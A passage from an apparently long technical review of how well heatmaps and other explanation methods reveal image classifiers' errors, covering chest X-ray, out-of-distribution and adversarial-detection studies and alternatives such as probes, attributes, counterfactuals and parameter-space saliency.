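The maps were poor at locating disease. On 520 findings at Stanford that radiologists had also marked, the highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the reference outline 57.5% of the time for the DenseNet and 38.1% for the transformer, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists' own marks. Yet the maps of both models passed the weight randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues.

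The first hypothesis held for the DenseNet when the researchers compared maps for the same finding. Maps for five of six findings were less concentrated on the chest at Stanford than at NIH, as were maps for four of ten findings in Hanoi, and none showed the opposite shift. But the shift disappeared when averaged over all findings, because the hospitals had different mixes of disease. The transformer's maps became more concentrated for some findings and less concentrated for others.

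These shifts could alert a hospital that something has changed, but they would not show whether the model had become worse. In Hanoi, the DenseNet ranked patients with each finding above those without it more reliably than at NIH, perhaps partly because the Hanoi labels were more accurate, so an alarm based on changed heatmaps could have gone off while the model was doing well.

To test the second hypothesis, the researchers measured how well enrichment separated correct flags from wrong ones. They used the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct flag scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. For comparison, they also calculated the AUROC for the margin, a simple measure of confidence defined as the distance between the class score and the threshold for a flag.

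| Model | Site | AUROC of enrichment | AUROC of margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| DenseNet | Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| DenseNet | Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |
| Transformer | NIH | 0.524 | 0.660 |
| Transformer | Stanford | 0.536 | 0.656 |
| Transformer | Hanoi | 0.522 | 0.681 |

The margin detected errors only modestly well, but it beat enrichment in every row. The DenseNet's maps were centred on the chest about as often for wrong flags as for correct ones. Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false alarm needs strong evidence for the finding, and this evidence lies in the chest, as it does when the finding is real.

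Enrichment might still catch errors that confidence misses. Although the DenseNet's class activation map adds up to its class score, enrichment depends on where the evidence lies and not on how much there is, and for flagged findings it was almost unrelated to the margin. To test the third hypothesis, the researchers therefore combined the measures in one formula:

s = σ(γ₀ + γ₁m + γ₂g + γ₃E)

Here m is the margin, g is the difference between the model's outputs for the X-ray and its mirror image, and σ converts the sum into a probability that the decision is correct. They estimated the weights γ on half of the NIH test patients and applied the formula to everyone else, with and without the last term.

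For flagged findings, adding enrichment changed the AUROC by between −0.023 and +0.005. The confidence intervals exclude a gain above 0.011 for either model at any site. The third hypothesis therefore failed, and the study was large enough that it is unlikely to have missed a useful effect of this kind.

### A warning sign that reversed

Adding enrichment made error detection worse for the DenseNet in Hanoi. At NIH, flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong after accounting for confidence, so the formula gave enrichment a negative weight (−0.071). Such flags were more often right in Hanoi, so the NIH formula lowered their estimated chance of being correct when it should have raised it.

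Chapagai and colleagues think much of the reversal came from the mix of findings. Suppose every map for an enlarged heart has an enrichment of 1.9 and every map for infiltration, a hazy patch in the lung, has 1.4, close to the NIH medians of 1.94 and 1.44. Enrichment then can't separate right flags from wrong ones within either finding. But if heart flags are right 30% of the time at one hospital and infiltration flags 50%, the more concentrated maps will be wrong more often there. If the rates are 70% and 30% at the next hospital, the more concentrated maps will be right more often. These percentages are invented, but the study's results fit this pattern. When the researchers examined findings one at a time, enrichment did little better than chance for the DenseNet, with median AUROCs of 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 at Hanoi.

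Refitting the formula with local labels gave enrichment a positive weight in Hanoi, but still did not reliably improve results for flagged findings. A hospital with enough labelled cases to do this could instead use them to adjust the thresholds, which mattered far more. With the NIH threshold, the DenseNet detected under 1% of the cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) at Stanford, although its scores still ranked patients with edema above those without it fairly well.

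The Hanoi results also show what enrichment could do at its best. The DenseNet raised 1,160 flags there, of which 656, or 56.6%, were false. Suppose the hospital has time to act on only half of them. Keeping the 580 with the largest margins lowers the false share to 42.1%, and keeping the 580 with the highest enrichment lowers it to 50.3%. In numbers of flags, this works out as follows:

| How the hospital chooses 580 flags | False flags kept | Correct flags kept | Correct flags set aside |
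|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 328 | 252 | 252 |
| Highest enrichment | 292 | 288 | 216 |
| Largest margin | 244 | 336 | 168 |

Enrichment removes 36 more false flags than a random choice would, and the margin removes 84 more. Even the margin sets aside 168 correct flags, so neither measure could safely be used alone to decide which patients to ignore. At NIH, choosing by enrichment was slightly worse than keeping every flag: 64.8% of the chosen flags were false, compared with 63.6% of all flags. Staff at a new hospital would not know beforehand whether choosing by enrichment would help.

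Maps for findings that the model did not flag were more informative. At all three sites, the DenseNet's missed findings had more concentrated maps than its correct negatives, because the evidence for them was often strong but just below the threshold. The margin already captured most of this information. When the researchers refitted the formula at Stanford, enrichment raised the AUROC for missed findings by 0.030 for the DenseNet and 0.052 for the transformer. To benefit from this, a hospital would need local labels and maps for findings the model had called absent. A system that displays maps only beside its flags does not compute those maps.

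No radiologist used the maps to judge predictions, so the study does not show what a radiologist could do with them. Enrichment is also a crude substitute for a radiologist's judgement, because a map centred on the wrong lung would score well, though a doctor might reject it at once. Other measures, such as disagreement between heatmap methods, might work better. The NIH labels came from automatic searches of written reports, so some flags counted as wrong there were probably right. Some findings at Stanford had very few cases.

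The result did not depend only on Grad-CAM. The researchers repeated the enrichment analysis on smaller samples with LIME and SHAP. LIME hides random combinations of image segments and records the effect on the output, while SHAP divides a prediction among the pixels by comparing the image with others. Both methods reproduced the DenseNet's change between NIH and Hanoi, but stayed near chance at every site for the transformer. For now, a map centred on the chest is not a reason to be more confident that a flag is correct.

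### Training networks to give steadier maps

If heatmaps become unreliable at new sites, one response is to train the network to keep them reliable. Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, began by measuring the problem on photographs from automatic wildlife cameras at four locations. They trained on three locations and tested on the fourth, repeating this until each location had been the test site. With ordinary training, the insertion score of the Grad-CAM maps averaged 0.778 on familiar locations and 0.584 on new ones. In some photographs the network named the animal correctly, but the map also highlighted tree branches.

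Their remedy adds a requirement to training. The software takes two photographs of the same kind of animal from different locations, x₁ and x₂, and blends them:

x_mix = τx₁ + (1 − τ)x₂

The number τ, between 0 and 1, sets the proportions in which two pictures are blended. The heatmap of the blended picture should equal the two pictures' heatmaps blended in the same proportions. Training penalises any difference, without anyone having to draw the correct regions by hand. A uniform map for every picture would satisfy this requirement without explaining anything, so a second penalty keeps the maps sparse.

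On camera locations the network had not seen, this training raised accuracy from 46.1% to 53.0% and the insertion score from 0.584 to 0.644. On a second collection, which combines four sets of everyday photographs, accuracy rose from 77.5% to 79.5%. The maps were evidently useful as a training signal.

More consistent maps did not always mean higher accuracy. In one comparison, Li and colleagues kept the penalty that encourages sparse maps but dropped the requirement that blended maps match. The resulting maps were the most consistent by the paper's own measure, but accuracy fell to 71.2%, compared with 74.6% for ordinary training and 80.2% for the full method. Nearly empty maps may score as consistent because they contain so little.

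Li and colleagues consider a map that highlights branches unreliable because they expect the features that identify an animal to be the same everywhere. But if the network did use the branches, the map was faithful and the network was at fault. Their method is worth using because it addresses that fault directly, but they did not test whether the new maps distinguish right predictions from wrong ones. A network trained to keep its maps on the animal might even show readers fewer signs of its errors.

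### Detectors built from attributions

A program can also examine the quantities behind a heatmap without showing a map to anyone. *GAIA* (2023) uses attribution gradients, the same kind of gradients from which Grad-CAM takes its weights, to detect out-of-distribution inputs:

1. The program computes the scores of all the classes for the image.
2. It computes the gradients of these scores with respect to the feature maps inside the network.
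3. It measures how abnormal the gradients are, in one of two ways known as GAIA-Z and GAIA-A.
4. It combines the measurements into one number by squaring them, adding them up and taking the square root.

GAIA-Z leaves the network unchanged. In the paper's own tests, its average AUROC ranged from 0.90 to 0.99. These are strong results, but they measure how well the method's score separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones, not how well it separates correct predictions from wrong ones.

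Strong results on one kind of unfamiliar input may not carry over to another. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested 40 detectors, including GAIA-A, on seven benchmarks. The detectors were usually better at spotting an unfamiliar object when it resembled what the network had learned to examine. The effect is named after a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white shirts often failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit.

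The clearest case involved a network that classified skin lesions as malignant or benign. Anthony and colleagues trained it on photographs without ink marks or colour charts, then tested whether detectors flagged photographs that contained them. Skin lesions are reddish brown, and one widely used detector, the Mahalanobis score, had an AUROC 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink. To test whether colour was responsible, they recoloured the charts without changing their texture, and most detectors again did better on the reddish versions.

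Networks trained on ordinary chest X-rays, in which the heart is bright, made it easier to detect bright squares pasted onto the image than dark ones. Training on X-rays with artificially darkened hearts reversed this, making dark squares easier to detect. How conspicuous an artifact is therefore depends on the task the network learned.

A likely reason lies in how some detectors measure strangeness. In a simple form, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

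d² = Σ_k z_k² / λ_k

Here z_k is how far the image lies from the training average along direction k of the network's internal features, and λ_k is the variance of the training images along that direction. A shift of 6 adds 9 to d² if the variance is 4, but only 1 if it is 36. Anthony and colleagues found that differences in ink colour tended to lie along directions of high variance, so they added little to d². Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions narrowed the gap, but choosing them requires already knowing that colour is the problem.

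Detectors that work on internal features lost an average of 0.071 AUROC when the colour did not resemble a lesion. Those based on the network's outputs or its last layers, the group in which the researchers place GAIA-A, lost only 0.015, partly because their scores were lower to begin with. On the colour charts, none of the 13 methods in that group exceeded an AUROC of 0.77, while several detectors based on internal features exceeded 0.95.

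The marks that were hard to detect also caused errors. The skin network's accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points on images with purple ink and 9 points on images with black ink. A person would see purple ink in the photograph without a heatmap, so it is sensible to look at the input before computing one.

Adversarial images are harder because there is nothing unusual to see. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, propose detecting them from the balance of positive and negative values in a heatmap. Their method, BiCAM, makes maps for vision transformers by combining attention weights with gradients, and it keeps the negative values that Grad-CAM discards. They summarise each map in one ratio:

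PNR = (sum of the positive values) / (sum of the sizes of the negative values)

They expected attacks to upset this balance. On photographs containing at least two kinds of object, three attacks raised the ratio by an average of 0.46 to 0.79, and the AUROC for detecting them was 0.764 to 0.842.

A deployed system could not use the score as Su and Luo define it, because the score is the ratio for the attacked image minus the ratio for its clean version. Someone who receives a suspicious image does not have the clean version, and if they did, they could compare the two images directly. Without the clean version, a ratio of 1.8 might have risen from 1.2 or might be normal for that photograph.

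The reported numbers are also hard to reconcile with that definition. If every clean image is its own reference, all clean images score exactly 0, and any attacked image whose ratio rises ranks above them. For one attack, the average rise was 0.57 with a standard deviation of 0.31. If the rises followed a bell curve, about 97% would be above zero and the AUROC would be about 0.97, but Su and Luo report 0.781. They may have used another reference for the clean images, such as an average, which would be closer to a practical detector.

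Su and Luo acknowledge that they did not compare the ratio with dedicated detectors or test it against an attacker who knows about it. Comparing it with the class scores would be just as useful, because an attack that raises the wrong class's score probably also increases the positive part of that class's map. The ratio may therefore partly duplicate the score.

### What people infer from heatmaps

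None of these studies asked people to use the maps, but *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) did. Participants who saw heatmaps predicted a classifier's output significantly more accurately than those who did not, but they were right only 60.7% of the time. The maps did not change how confident participants felt. The paper describes the maps as being of negligible use for images in which the classifier had missed the object, which is consistent with missing evidence being hard to show on a heatmap.

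Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, asked graduates in information and communication technology to judge a classifier's accuracy. Participants had to pass a short comprehension test about heatmaps. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, they saw three photographs with heatmaps, with each participant seeing heatmaps from only one method. They then estimated what percentage of that class a ResNet-50 would classify correctly, and judged which of six further photographs it would get right.

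| Method | Average error in the accuracy estimate | Wrong judgements about the further photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18 percentage points | 37% |
| Guided backpropagation | 20 percentage points | 39% |
| LIME | 21 percentage points | 40% |

Grad-CAM was significantly better than both other methods for estimating accuracy, but significantly better than only LIME for judging single photographs. Part of its advantage may come from the display, because only the Grad-CAM maps were laid over a clearly visible photograph.

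It is unclear whether any of the maps helped, because no group worked without them. Kares and colleagues describe the error rates as only slightly better than chance, but chance may be too low a baseline. If a network is right about 75% of the time, someone who answers "correct" for every photograph will be wrong only about 25% of the time. Similarly, if the true accuracies of the classes were spread evenly between 50% and 100%, someone who always answered 75% would be off by 12.5 percentage points on average. A group that saw only the photographs would have shown whether the maps helped people do better than these simple strategies or distracted people from them.

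Participants were nevertheless satisfied with the explanations, rating them about 3.9 out of 5, with no significant difference between methods. Guided backpropagation scored best on four of seven mathematical measures, including deletion, but it was not the method that helped people most. User satisfaction and a good deletion score are therefore poor substitutes for testing whether people can use a map to recognise errors.

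### From the images examined to new ones

The participants had to draw conclusions about six photographs from heatmaps of three others. Some critics argue that heatmaps in general are unsuited to this kind of inference. A heatmap shows at most which features of one input influenced one output, so it can't support conclusions about inputs far from those already examined. They add that people could learn as much by running the network on a varied set of test images and looking for patterns in its mistakes.

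The argument is convincing when someone inspects maps before deployment and then trusts the network elsewhere. A hundred maps that highlight lungs at one hospital do not show how the network will behave with an unfamiliar type of scanner.

Heatmaps can still suggest a broader hypothesis. In Selvaraju and colleagues' experiment with a classifier that distinguished doctors from nurses, the maps suggested a gender bias, which the team confirmed by checking the training data and retraining the network. It is an open question whether the team would have reached the same idea as quickly by looking at mistakes on test images.

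The objection still applies to the safeguard described at the start of this section, even though the software computes a new map for every image and nobody has to extrapolate from old ones. The reader has to assume that a sensible-looking map makes a prediction more likely to be right, and people can only test that assumption on cases where they know the correct answer, which usually come from somewhere else. The chest X-ray study tested it directly, and for one of its two networks the relation changed direction between hospitals. A hospital that wants to rely on heatmaps would first have to check them against its own labelled cases, which would also show directly how often the network is wrong.

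## Explaining a wrong prediction without a heatmap

Even a faithful heatmap shows only locations, and the location of a faint pattern spread over a dog and a wall explains very little. Other methods identify the properties a network detected, search for a change that would correct the prediction, or trace the error to particular filters. Another option is to train a network whose errors are easier to understand. Researchers have tested most of these methods on errors with a visible cause, so the methods help less with the airliner prediction than with an ordinary mistake.

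### Concepts inside the network

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads one concept from the values inside a network. To build a probe for "sphere", researchers label a set of images by whether they show something spherical, run the network on them and record the values h in one layer. They then find the weights v and the constant a that best predict the labels:

P(sphere) = σ(v · h + a)

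Here σ converts the sum into a probability. The network stays unchanged. A heatmap might highlight the outline of a lemon, but a probe can indicate whether the network represents the fruit as oval or round.

In 2024, a research team used probes to follow an attack on CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. They labelled photographs of 36 classes of fruit and vegetables by colour, shape and background, and trained a separate probe for every concept and layer. They then altered a photograph of a lemon in small steps until a classifier built on CLIP classified it as a tomato. In the last layer, the probes' probability for "ovaloid" fell and their probability for "sphere" rose. The "sphere" probability did not change in the first layer or a middle one. When the team pushed a lemon towards "banana", which is also yellow, the "yellow" probability stayed constant in all three layers.

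The network may have answered "tomato" because it detected something round, but the team called the results preliminary. They were not fully confident that the probes measured the intended concepts, and they suspected that "sphere" might appear only in later layers because of how they had labelled the images.

The "sphere" probe's output may also just reflect the network's prediction. Its training images showed fruit and vegetables, so it could succeed partly by recognising tomatoes. Suppose the classifier's weights for "tomato" are w and the probe's weights are v, with w · w = 1 and v · w = 0.6. An attack that adds 10w to h raises the tomato score by 10 and the probe's sum by 6, whether or not the altered pixels contain anything round. Testing the probe on footballs and other round objects that are not food would help to show whether it detects roundness or tomatoes.

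The team proposed detecting attacks by checking whether early and late probes disagree. In one attacked image, the probability of a concept rose from 0.2 in the first layer to 0.8 in a later one and then fell to 0. However, a concept that appears only in late layers is not by itself a sign of an invisible attack. *Dyslexify* (2025) used probes to study typographic attacks, in which someone places a misleading word on a picture. In every CLIP model tested, probes for the word did poorly in the early layers, improved sharply in the second half of the network and exceeded 99% accuracy at the last layer, even though the word was in plain view.

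Probes also require someone to name and label the concepts in advance. To investigate the airliner, researchers would have to guess that "metallic" or "wing" might matter, and their list would leave out any pattern that people have no word for. The team had not yet tried their probes on the attacks Nakkiran designed to exploit the flaws of a single network.

*Backdoor as Probe* (2026) describes a defence for CLIP that needs no named concepts. It computes the average shift in a layer's values between clean images and their attacked versions, and favours directions in which attacks cause large shifts but clean images cause little activity. It then edits that layer's weights so that a shift in those directions produces a strong additional response. In a test, this response separated 1,000 clean images from 1,000 adversarial ones. The method can warn that an image resembles known attacks, but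 it does not describe what the network mistook for an airliner.

### Attributes and whether the picture contains them

Attributes are properties people use to describe a class, such as a blue head or a red belly. *Interpreting Adversarial Examples with Attributes* (Gulshad, Metzen and colleagues, 2019) compares a photograph of a red-winged blackbird with an attacked version that the network classified as a red-faced cormorant. The saliency maps of the two images looked much alike, but the predicted value for the attribute "orange wing" was lower in the attacked version and the value for "red head" was higher.

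Their method has four steps:

1. A ResNet-152 converts the image into a list of features, θ(x).
2. A learned matrix of weights, W, converts these features into a value for each attribute, A = θ(x)W.
3. The program compares A with the attribute list of every class and chooses the nearest class.
4. A separate object detector searches the picture for the attributes that changed most and draws a box around any it finds.

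The last step checks for visible evidence, which a heatmap cannot do. On attacked images, the detector found attributes that the true and wrong classes shared, such as "long wing", but not those unique to the wrong class, because the picture did not contain them. In one example where the attack aimed at a randomly chosen class, the detector found none of the listed attributes. A user would learn which properties the network's features suggest and that the detector cannot find them in the picture.

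An attribute can be present even if the detector draws no box for it. The detector learned 400 attributes from a different collection of photographs, and these may not include one as specific as a multicoloured breast.

Gulshad, Akata and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes*, tested how well attributes predict the class in three datasets and compared the attribute-based classifier with an ordinary one that predicts the class directly.

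| Collection | Images | Classes | Attributes per class | Accuracy of ordinary classifier | Accuracy of attribute-based classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals with Attributes 2 | 37,322 | 50 | 85 | 93.53% | 93.83% |
| Large Attribute Dataset | 78,017 | 230 | 359 | 80.00% | 82.77% |
| Caltech-UCSD Birds | 11,788 | 200 | 312 | 81.00% | 76.90% |

These figures are for clean images. The weakest of three attacks reduced the ordinary classifier's accuracy from 81% to 31% on birds and from 93.53% to 70.54% on the 50 animal classes. The attribute-based classifier lost about 20 percentage points on each dataset.

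The researchers count this as robustness, but it is a problem if the attributes are supposed to explain the ordinary classifier's errors. On the attacked bird images, the ordinary classifier was wrong 69% of the time and the attribute-based one about 43%. So for at least a quarter of the images, the ordinary classifier was wrong while the attributes still pointed to the right class. In those cases the attributes describe the bird but don't explain the ordinary classifier's answer. A user should first check that the attributes lead to the same wrong class as the ordinary classifier.

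The attacks targeted only the ordinary classifier. Somebody who knew about the attribute predictor or the detector could try to fool them as well.

*Explaining with Counter Visual Attributes and Examples* (Gulshad and Smeulders, 2020) adds a photograph to the list of attributes. If an attack turns "cardinal" into "pine grosbeak", the software shows the photograph of a pine grosbeak whose attributes are closest to those predicted for the attacked image. This helps a user who does not know what a pine grosbeak looks like. For the airliner, it would show a picture of an aircraft, but not what the aircraft has in common with the dog.

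### A change that would correct the answer

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different output. For example, a network shown a cardinal might have answered "pine grosbeak" if the bird had had a plain head and a black beak. For a wrong prediction, the useful counterfactual is a change that would produce the right answer. Unlike a heatmap, a counterfactual shows what should be different as well as where, and anyone can check it by running the network on the changed image.

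Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, define a visual counterfactual for an image x and a desired class t as

x^(t) = the image z that maximises P_t(z), subject to ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε

The method searches for an image that maximizes P_t, the probability of class t, within a distance ε of the original image. An adversarial attack aimed at class t is defined the same way, and on an ordinary network the result looks like one. In one example, the network quickly became very confident in class t, but the only change in the picture was fine noise.

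On an adversarial image, the smallest correction may be even fainter than the attack. In the linear example used earlier, reversing about a third of the attack is enough to restore "dog". Spread evenly, this change would move each pixel value by about 0.32/255, less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. The clean, attacked and corrected photographs would look identical to the user, so the counterfactual would be valid but would not show why the network had answered "airliner".

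One way to avoid invisible changes is to replace part of the picture with the same part of a photograph from another class. Gulshad and Smeulders object that this requires two photographs that closely match in scale, viewpoint, scene and lighting. Someone with a hypothesis can also make a visible change by hand, such as placing the jay that a model mistook for a heron against a different background.

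### Networks that resist faint patterns

Augustin and colleagues changed the network so that faint noise would no longer suffice. They combined adversarial training on familiar images with a similar procedure for unfamiliar ones, and called the result RATIO. Training minimises the sum of two averages:

average over familiar images of [ max over z near x of L(z, true class) ] + λ · average over unfamiliar images of [ max over z near x of L(z, all classes equally likely) ]

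L is the network's error when we treat the given answer as correct, and λ sets the weight of the second part. The first part trains the network to keep the right answer under the worst small alteration. The second trains it to keep its confidence low on unfamiliar images, even after someone has altered them to raise it.

The table shows the results for CIFAR-10. The attack could move the image by a distance of up to 0.5.

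| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack | Average confidence on unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 0.0% | 62.0% |
| Adversarial | 94.0% | 65.0% | 55.2% |
| RATIO | 93.5% | 70.5% | 33.9% |

RATIO lowers accuracy by 2.7 percentage points here and by about 7 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The RATIO network is much less confident on unfamiliar images than the other networks, but its confidence is still well above the 10% that would indicate complete uncertainty between ten classes.

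Counterfactuals for the robust networks contained recognisable features, such as pointed ears for cats, wheels for cars and antlers for deer. For a photograph of a dog that every network had misclassified, the researchers produced one series of images that moved towards "dog" and another that increased confidence in the wrong answer. Such features already appeared at a distance of 1.0, which in a CIFAR-10 image is a typical change of 4.6/255 per pixel value. The features were judged by eye, and the researchers note that misaligned features often make the counterfactuals for larger photographs look synthetic.

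When unfamiliar images were altered to increase confidence in the class a network had predicted, networks with adversarial training alone became confident before strong features of that class were visible. RATIO generally became confident only after such features had appeared. This is useful for inputs with no visible evidence of the predicted class, because a low confidence score warns the user without an explanation.

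However, explaining a robust network does not explain the original one, because the two have different weights and robust training suppresses the faint patterns that may have caused the original error. On the 50 animal classes, adversarial training raised accuracy under the weakest attack from 70.54% to 92.15%. Gulshad and colleagues found that when the robust network classified images correctly, their attributes again fitted the true class. For an attacked painted bunting, the explanation from a robust network might therefore be "blue head". That would explain a prediction of "painted bunting" well, but the original network predicted a different class.

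Comparing the prediction with a robust network's can still help explain the error. If the robust network confidently classifies the airliner photograph as a boxer, the original error probably depended on something faint. If both networks make the same mistake, the visible content is a more likely cause, and the robust network's counterfactual may help identify which content. Either result is only a clue, since two networks can make the same mistake for different reasons.

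### Attacks that people can describe

Another approach is to keep the original network and search for visible things that fool it. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) did this in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* by using an image generator to create patches. They adjusted values inside the generator rather than the pixels themselves, which makes the patch more likely to contain recognisable objects. The patch covers a sixteenth of the picture, and they optimised it over many photographs, positions and transformations so that it would not depend on the details of one image.

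In one case, the researchers looked for patches that would make a ResNet-50 classify bees as flies. A patch made by adjusting pixels looked like noise, but one made with the generator contained coloured circles. This suggested that the network associates a bee beside coloured balls with "fly". To test this, the researchers pasted a traffic light into a photograph that the network had classified as a bee with 55% confidence. The network then classified it as a fly with 97% confidence.

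This test is the most valuable part of the method because the traffic light came from an ordinary picture, so it could not contain a hidden pattern that the search had introduced into the patch. The test therefore provides support that the patch alone could not for the claim that coloured circles matter.

The patches also did more than show the network a small picture of the target class. When the researchers pasted in resized photographs of that class instead, the network's average confidence in it was only 0.24%. When they printed ten of the best patches and photographed each beside nine household objects, the average confidence in the target class was 31%, but it varied widely.

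The evidence for the pasting tests is limited, and Casper, Nadeau and colleagues describe their evaluation as a proof of concept. They show four kinds of pasted image and illustrate each with the six photographs, out of 50, in which the target class gained most. For three of the four kinds, they tried up to ten natural pictures before choosing one.

The method shows what can fool a network, which may differ from what did fool it on a particular image. A search for patches that make the network classify boxers as airliners might find that it associates patches of blue with aircraft. This would be worth knowing before deployment, but it would not explain the attacked photograph, because the attack added nothing visible.

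### Tracing an error to filters

Levin, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Where do Models go Wrong?*, ask which of the network's weights are implicated in an error. They call the method parameter-space saliency. For an image x with true class y, it begins with the gradient of the network's error, L, with respect to each weight θ_i:

s_i = |∂L(x, y) / ∂θ_i|

The software averages these values over the weights of each filter. Filters in early layers have large values for almost every image, so it then compares each filter with its usual behaviour:

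ŝ_k = (s_k − μ_k) / σ_k

Here s_k is the average for filter k, and μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation of s_k over a separate set of images. A high ŝ_k means that the filter's weights matter unusually much for the error on this image.

For a very confident mistake, this is a contrastive explanation. The gradient of L is the probability-weighted sum of the gradients of all the class scores, minus the gradient of the true class's score. If "airliner" has a probability of 0.9999 and the true class is "boxer", the gradient of L is approximately the gradient of S_airliner − S_boxer. The method therefore finds the filters where a small adjustment would most change the gap between the two classes' scores.

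Levin and colleagues tested the ranking by switching off the highest-ranked filters of a ResNet-50 for every ImageNet validation image that the network had misclassified. Switching off 100 filters lowered confidence in the wrong class by up to 30%, compared with about 7% for random filters. Switching off about 30 filters corrected the most images, 12% of those misclassified.

The fall in confidence is weak evidence that these filters were malfunctioning. Levin and colleagues report that switching off the highest-ranked filters also lowers confidence on correctly classified images, so the method may simply find influential filters. The corrected predictions are stronger evidence, but 88% of the errors remained.

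A second test gives better evidence. The researchers used one misclassified image to adjust the highest-ranked filters in a single step, then checked whether the network also improved on other errors with a similar pattern of filters. It improved more than when they adjusted random or low-ranked filters. Adjusting 150 filters, about 0.6% of the total, corrected the chosen images as often as adjusting the whole network.

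The groups of similar errors can themselves be informative. One group contained beagles classified as basset hounds and basset hounds classified as beagles. The photographs showed the dogs from above or left out their legs, and leg length is a major difference between the breeds. A heatmap of one such photograph could not have highlighted the missing legs, but a person who sees several together can notice what they all lack. Comparing images by the network's ordinary features did not produce such groups, because the network had classified most of the nearest images correctly.

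The method can also lead back to the image by finding the pixels that most affect the chosen filters. In a photograph of a great white shark that the network had classified as a killer whale, these pixels covered a seal and a boat. The researchers tested this by covering parts of the picture:

| Photograph | Probability of "great white shark" | Probability of "killer whale" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.07% | 78.36% |
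| Seal covered | 11.83% | 53.47% |
| Seal and boat covered | 43.93% | 24.24% |
| Larger area covered | 58.73% | 12.88% |

The seal alone did not account for the error. ImageNet's photographs of killer whales often include structures that look like the boat, so the network may have learned to associate the combination with that class. When the researchers pasted the same region into 40 other photographs of great white sharks, the probability of "killer whale" rose in 39, but by only 3.75% on average. The region evidently contributes to the error but is not enough to cause it in most pictures.

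All these tests used ordinary mistakes. An attack that slightly changes hundreds of feature maps might cause an error that cannot be traced to a small group of filters, and a list of filters would not show a user what the attacker had added. The method also requires the true class, so it can help diagnose only errors that are already known.

### Matching the method to the error

The choice of method depends on what the user suspects and what is available besides the image. Each method yields a hypothesis, so the table includes a check that could disprove it.

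| Suspected error | Method worth trying | How to check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion between two similar classes | Attributes | See whether the attributes lead to the same wrong class and whether a person can find them in the picture |
| Another object or misleading surroundings | Parameter-space saliency with its pixel map | Cover the highlighted area, and then random areas of the same size |
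| A hidden or missing part of the object | Other errors that involve similar filters | See whether the same part is missing, and test photographs that show it |
| Misleading words in the picture | A linear probe for the word | Cover the word |
| The same mistake on many images | Feature-level adversarial patches | Paste a natural picture of the suspected object into new photographs |
| An attack, with the clean image available | Probes or attributes on both images | Test the probes on unrelated objects that have the same property |
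| An attack, without the clean image | Attributes that a detector cannot find, and a robust network as a second opinion | Try the same procedure on ordinary images to see how often it gives a false alarm |
| A flaw in one network | Copies retrained from different random starting points | See whether most of the copies classify the image correctly |
| An input unlike the training data | A network trained to be unsure about unfamiliar images | Measure its confidence on unfamiliar images that it did not see in training |
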